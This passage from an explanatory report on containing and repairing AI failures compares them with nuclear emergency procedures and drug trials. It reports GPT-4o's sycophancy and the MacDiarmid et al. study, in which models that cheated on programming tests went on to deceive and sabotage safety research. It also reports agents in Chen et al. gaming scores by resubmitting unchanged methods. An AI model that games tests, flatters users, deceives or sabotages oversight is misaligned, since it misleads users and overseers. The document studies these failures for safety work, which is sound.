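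The totals also depend on whether anyone has looked for failures. Anthropic's earliest case dated from April, but nobody found it until the review in July. By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. A developer that has never searched its transcripts can truthfully report no incidents. A count is therefore easier to interpret when the company also publishes how many runs it searched and what it searched for, as Anthropic did.

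## Containing and repairing failures

The retailer could have contained the lamp failure on the day of the complaint by sending every question about returns to its staff. It could not repair the failure until its engineer found the bug in the rebuild job.

Containment can start from the symptom alone, and it is usually safest as close as possible to the point where people encounter the failure. Blocking returns answers on the website would have worked for all five suspected causes. One of these was an old answer in the website's cache, which the website would have kept showing even if the model had been told not to discuss returns.

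Containment can also make repair harder. If staff rebuild the index as a precaution, they may overwrite the August page that would have shown what went wrong, so they should copy the index and the logs first. A workaround left in place can hide other faults, as Anthropic's did for eight months. The failure record should therefore stay open after containment and name the person responsible for it.

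### Nuclear procedures after Three Mile Island

Nuclear reactor operators have had to act before they knew the cause, with far less time than the retailer. Until 1979, most emergency procedures at US reactors were event-based, meaning each was written for a particular accident, such as a broken pipe. Operators read their instruments, decided which accident they had, and followed the procedure for it.

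Lochbaum (2016), in *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants*, describes two weaknesses of procedures written for specific accidents. Workers had to diagnose the cause before they knew what to do, and even the right procedure helped little when the equipment it relied on was broken or unavailable. A procedure for one accident also gives poor guidance when two things go wrong together.

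At the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped, and pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system. A relief valve opened as it should, but then stuck open. A light in the control room went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, although it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours.

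The operators at Three Mile Island were watching the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that normally shows how full the system is. The level rose because water was moving towards the open valve at the top of the tank. The operators concluded that the system was too full and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half of the core melted. The President's Commission on the accident found that mechanical malfunctions had started it and human errors had made it much worse.

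The high water level was a real symptom, but reacting to it was the mistake. So the new procedures had to rely on symptoms that show whether the reactor is safe in any kind of accident, rather than tell operators to respond to whatever looked abnormal. The temperature and pressure of the cooling water together show whether it is boiling, and the operators at Three Mile Island had both readings.

The procedures that followed centre on critical safety functions. In one widely used version, operators check that the chain reaction has stopped, the core is being cooled, its heat has somewhere to go, the reactor vessel and containment building are sound, and there is enough water. Each function has measurable limits and steps for restoring it, including alternatives if the first pump or valve doesn't work. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wanted operators to be able to control an upset without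 first diagnosing the event that started it, according to its *Task HF4*.

Operators still do some diagnosis. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, describes them following a fixed series of checks to choose a procedure, so they don't have to work out the event itself. The approach also covers accidents that nobody predicted. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the procedures of the US boiling-water reactor owners' group are based on instrument readings and aren't limited to accidents analysts have postulated.

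*Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines*, a report by Wood-Leaver and Associates from the early 1980s, raised a serious objection to the new approach. It concluded that the approach could work in theory, but warned that very different accidents can produce similar symptoms, so operators who watch only a few functions may misread the situation and respond ineffectively. The report's remedy was to trace many possible accidents through the procedures in advance and check that the instructions would work in each one.

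The Point Lepreau station in Canada dealt with the problem by keeping both cause-based and symptom-based procedures, as Colquhoun, Johnson and colleagues describe in *Emergency Operating Procedures Based on Thermodynamic State*. If operators recognise the cause and a procedure exists for it, they use that procedure. The symptom-based procedures cover upsets in which critical safety measurements have gone outside their limits, and operators can use them without recognising the cause.

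The principles behind the new procedures were good, but when the NRC began auditing the procedures in 1984, it found signs that many plants were not developing or using them properly. In 1988 it shifted its inspections from checking whether plants had followed the required process to checking whether the procedures were technically sound and usable.

An AI team can write the same kind of plan by listing what it must protect, whatever has gone wrong:

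| What to protect | Sign of trouble | Containment |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' money | The assistant states a term that differs from the current policy | Send questions about that policy to staff |
| Customers' privacy | One customer sees another's data | Take the shared conversation store offline |
| Data that nobody can restore | An agent tries to delete files outside its own folder | Suspend its permission to delete |
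| Other organisations' systems | An agent under test connects to an outside address | Cut its network access |

The last two actions have to be automatic, since an agent can delete a database in seconds. The team should also test each action on several different faults before it needs to use it, as Wood-Leaver and Associates recommended for reactors. Such a test would have revealed the problem with the website's cache.

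### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI contained a failure of this kind in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives most of these dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
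| 24–25 April | OpenAI releases the update |
| 27 April | It decides that the model's behaviour is unacceptable and, late that night, changes the system prompt to reduce the harm |
| 28 April | It starts to restore the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
| By 30 April | It publishes a first explanation |
| 2 May | It publishes a fuller account of the training changes |

The first explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The software developer Simon Willison called it "relatively thin". The second explanation described several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting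 sycophancy. It also believed that user ratings had probably contributed to the sycophancy, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

By then, users had been back on the old model for about three days. Waiting for the explanation would have kept them on the sycophantic model longer, and the explanation was still tentative when it came. OpenAI called it an early assessment and wrote that each change "may have played a part".

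The new system prompt was clearly containment, since the weights stayed the same. The rollback is harder to classify. In one sense it was a repair, because it removed the update, which was a cause of the sycophancy. But it also removed whatever was good in the update, and OpenAI's engineers couldn't learn from it which changes to leave out next time. If they had shipped the same combination again, the sycophancy would probably have returned. So for the people who train the model, the rollback was containment, and the repair would be a new update without the fault.

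To find that repair, OpenAI could retrain the model several times, leaving out a different change or combination of changes each time. Its account describes no such experiment, but it does describe testing for sycophancy before each release, a safeguard that doesn't depend on the experiment. OpenAI had no such test in April, and it launched the update even though some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off.

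A rollback requires a good earlier version. The retailer's assistant could go back to its August configuration, for example, but it would still have the August returns policy.

### When a good repair looks like a weak one

A repair that removes only one of a symptom's causes can look weak when its effect is averaged over all cases with that symptom. The trials of mepolizumab, an asthma drug, are a well-documented example.

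Doctors diagnose asthma largely from symptoms and from how well a patient can breathe out. Some patients have many eosinophils, a type of white blood cell, in their airways, and these cells contribute to severe attacks. The drug mepolizumab blocks interleukin-5, a signalling protein that eosinophils need to develop and survive.

Flood-Page and colleagues (2007), in *A study to evaluate safety and efficacy of mepolizumab*, tested the drug on 362 patients who still had symptoms despite inhaled steroids. Patients didn't need a high eosinophil count to enroll. They received three monthly infusions of a placebo or one of two doses of the drug. The drug sharply reduced eosinophils in the blood and sputum, as its designers intended. Yet no clinical measure, including breathing tests, symptoms and quality of life, improved significantly. Attacks seemed to become less frequent at the higher dose,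 but chance could have explained the difference (P = 0.065).

Haldar and colleagues (2009), in *Mepolizumab and exacerbations of refractory eosinophilic asthma*, chose their patients more narrowly. All 61 had treatment-resistant asthma, repeated severe attacks in the past and signs of eosinophilic inflammation. For a year, 29 received monthly infusions of mepolizumab and 32 received a placebo. Patients on the drug averaged 2.0 severe attacks, compared with 3.4 in the placebo group, a reduction of 43% (95% confidence interval 8% to 68%).

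The first trial probably failed partly because it included the wrong patients. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Efficacy of Anti-Interleukin-5 Therapy with Mepolizumab in Patients with Asthma*, combined the trials and found that the odds of having an attack were 82% lower with the drug in eosinophilic asthma. They were 44% lower in mild or moderate asthma, where the result was also compatible with no effect. But the 44% figure comes from Flood-Page and colleagues' trial alone, which gave the drug for only twelve weeks to patients who had not been selected for frequent attacks. A short trial with few attacks can easily miss a reduction in them.

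The patients in the two trials may also have been more alike than their labels suggest. *Anti-IL5 therapy for asthma and beyond* (Mukherjee, Sehmi and Nair, 2014) describes likely responders as having frequent attacks and more than 0.3 billion eosinophils per litre of blood. In its table, the median for every group in the 2007 trial was at least 0.3 billion, so roughly half or more of those patients would have been at or above that level.

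Better evidence for the role of eosinophils comes from comparing patients within the same trials. *Baseline Characteristics of Patients Enrolled in Clinical Trials of Biologics* describes an analysis of two later trials in which the drug reduced attacks by 52% among patients with at least 150 eosinophils per microlitre of blood and by 70% among those with at least 500. It worked less well in patients with fewer than 150. Length of treatment and choice of measure can't explain that pattern, because they were the same for patients above and below that threshold.

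The choice of measure also mattered. Even in Haldar and colleagues' trial, the drug had no significant effect on day-to-day symptoms or the main breathing test. An AI team could similarly misjudge a repair by measuring average answer quality when the fault caused only rare, serious errors.

The dilution is easy to calculate. Suppose one cause is behind 25 of the retailer's 100 weekly complaints about outdated policies, and a fix removes 80% of the failures from that cause. It prevents 20 complaints, so the total falls by only 20%:

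0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20

Random variation makes the effect harder to see. If complaints arrive independently, the difference between a week with 100 expected complaints and a week with 80 varies by about 13 either way, so a fall of 20 could easily go unnoticed in a single pair of weeks. Among complaints from the cause in question, the expected number falls from 25 to 5 and the difference varies by only about 5 or 6, so the same fall of 20 is easy to see.

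A fix for one cause can also make another worse. For example, telling the retailer's assistant to rely only on the documents in its input would correct most wrong answers that come from an old rule in the weights. But if the model had sometimes given the right answer despite a stale page, it would now repeat the page's error. If the instruction prevents 20 complaints and creates 10, the total falls by only 10, and staff may discard the instruction as weak. Keeping it and repairing the index would work better, but staff can discover that only by counting the complaints from each cause separately.

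### One cause behind several symptoms

Grouping by symptom can also lead a team to fix one visible effect of a cause and miss the rest. In an Anthropic study (MacDiarmid et al., 2025), models that learned to cheat on programming tests also became more likely to deceive and to sabotage work. The researchers first gave the models information about ways to cheat, then trained them on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training. One cheat made a program exit early in a way that the tests recorded as success. Someone classifying by symptom would put that cheat in one group, a false statement about the model's aims in another, and sabotage of safety research in a third.

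The researchers then applied ordinary safety training, which rewards good answers in chat-style conversations. Afterwards the models behaved well in tests that resembled those conversations but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools and works through many steps. A team that tested the models only in chats would have wrongly concluded that the problem was fixed.

In inoculation prompting, the researchers told the models during training that cheating was acceptable. This prevented most of the deception and sabotage but not the cheating. The proposed explanation is that training normally links cheating with misconduct in general, and that permission breaks the link. The researchers also prevented the wider misbehaviour by preventing the cheating, and reduced it with safety training on more varied situations.

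Because the researchers had taught the models how to cheat, the study is better evidence that this spread can happen than of how often it does. It is still a good reason to check for related symptoms after a repair. Training against a visible sign of a fault can hide the sign without removing the fault, and *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common interventions can leave misbehaviour that still appears when the context contains certain triggers. The checks should therefore include some situations unlike the repair training and some that resemble the training in which the fault first arose.

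### Repairs without a known mechanism

Some repairs work long before anyone can explain them. The British navy began issuing lemon juice against scurvy in 1795, more than a century before chemists isolated vitamin C. But nobody knew which property of lemons to preserve when the navy switched to West Indian limes in the 1860s. Their juice contains much less of the vitamin, and scurvy later reappeared on polar expeditions.

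Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, offer a possible example from AI. They gave AI agents the task of reducing ten failures in small open-weight models, including sycophancy, deception, hallucination and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. They defined each failure by behaviour. Sycophancy, for instance, meant giving in to a user's stated belief instead of keeping to the truth. The procedure contains no step for finding out why the model behaves that way:

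1. Several agents survey the published research on the failure.
2. Five others, running on Claude Opus 4.8, each propose a training method and write it up before seeing any result.
3. Another model checks the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on test data or copying a stronger model.
4. The agent trains the faulty model for about half an hour on one GPU.
5. A separate program scores the result on three to five benchmarks, and the agents use the scores to choose their next attempts, for up to 48 hours.

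The scoring discourages a method that cures one symptom and worsens another. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculate how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score the training has closed:

closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half of the gap to 1.0. The overall score is the geometric mean of the gap closed on each benchmark. If a method closes 80% of the gap on one of two benchmarks and 20% on the other, it scores 40%, whereas an ordinary average would give 50%. If it makes no progress on one of them, it scores zero. Any method that clearly damages the model's general abilities is rejected.

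For all ten failures, the leading method improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Models treated with the methods chosen for further testing also did better than the original model in nearly all simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, and the methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over, so a repair based on symptoms seems to need several different measures of the same symptom.

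The study is only a partial counter-case. It is good evidence that developers can reduce a failure without diagnosing the particular model that has it. But the agents started from the research literature, so they did have causal knowledge. For instance, one of their methods against jailbreaks was to edit a direction in the model's internal activity that earlier researchers had found to control refusal. A doctor who prescribes a standard drug without further tests relies on other people's research in much the same way.

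The results also don't show that the training removed the causes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their tests are only proxies for behaviour in real use, and that they didn't check whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. The methods might have suppressed the behaviour only in the kinds of situation tested. The further benchmark and the conversations make this less likely, but the training in MacDiarmid and colleagues' study also looked successful until the researchers tested a different kind of task.

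A second experiment has a similar limit. Claude Sonnet 5 searched for training data to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and after about 60 hours the resulting model scored 65% on an automated behavioural audit. The released model, with Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The search used that same audit to choose between methods, so the 65% is probably somewhat inflated.

The agents also tried to improve scores without improving models. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts and excluded those attempts from the methods they reported. In 26 of the 39, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, which is the same mistake as crediting a repair when a rerun happens to succeed.

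This method can be used only for failures that already have good tests. Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures as a problem for future research, because the agents have no score to improve. Someone has to notice and describe a new failure before anyone can treat it this way.

### Fix now or diagnose first

Once a failure is contained, the team has to decide whether to try the likeliest fix at once or to find the cause first. A simple rule compares the expected costs. Let p be the probability of the likeliest cause, L the loss from applying the wrong fix, and D the cost of diagnosis. Trying the likeliest fix at once has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L. Diagnosis costs D, after which the team applies the right fix. The cost of the right fix itself is left out, on the assumption that the team pays it in the end either way. It should therefore diagnose first when

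D < (1 − p) × L

Suppose a wrong fix causes a loss of 10 units and diagnosis a loss of 2. If an engineer acts without diagnosing, her expected loss is 10 × (1 − p), where p is the probability that she is right about the cause. This is less than 2 when p is above 0.8. Shah and colleagues found that dependency drift caused 93% of installation errors in agent software, so the expected loss is 0.07 × 10 = 0.7 and she should fix the dependencies immediately. State-management problems caused 50% of agent behaviour anomalies, so the expected loss is 5 and she should diagnose first.

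The engineer has to estimate p from cases like their own. If drift caused only about half of the installation errors at their company, the same symptom would require diagnosis. The uncertainty from small samples has little effect on the decisions here. The 95% interval for behaviour anomalies was 31% to 69%, and every value in it gives the same decision. The interval for installation errors, 77% to 98%, lies almost entirely above 80%.

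L depends on how easily the team can undo the fix. The team loses little by rebuilding an index that was fine, as long as the engineer keeps a copy of the old one. Retraining a model is expensive and can introduce new faults. If L is smaller than D, the rule favours acting at once, however uncertain the cause. An easy, reversible fix also tests the suspected cause.

The rule rests on several assumptions that often fail in practice. It treats each failure as having one cause, though a stale page and an old rule in the weights may both need fixing. It assumes that the right fix works and that all wrong fixes are equally bad. It also assumes that diagnosis is always correct and that delay does no harm, and relaxing these two assumptions is most likely to change the decision.

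Suppose diagnosis finds the right cause with probability r, and a wrong diagnosis leads to a wrong fix. Diagnosing first then has an expected cost of D + (1 − r) × L, and it is worthwhile only when

D < (r − p) × L

With p = 0.75 and the other values unchanged, a perfect diagnosis is worth doing, because 2 is less than 2.5. If the diagnosis is right only 90% of the time, the right-hand side falls to 1.5, and the engineer should try the most likely fix instead. This matters for automated tools that look for the faulty step in an agent's run, since many of them are right less than half the time on natural failures.

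Delay adds to the loss from diagnosing first. In the behaviour anomalies example, with p at 0.5, suppose a perfect diagnosis takes four days. If the failure does 1 unit of harm a day, diagnosing first loses 2 + 4 = 6, which is more than the expected loss of 5 from acting at once. If containment reduces the daily loss to 0.2 units, including any loss from the containment itself, diagnosing first loses only 2.8 and is the better choice.
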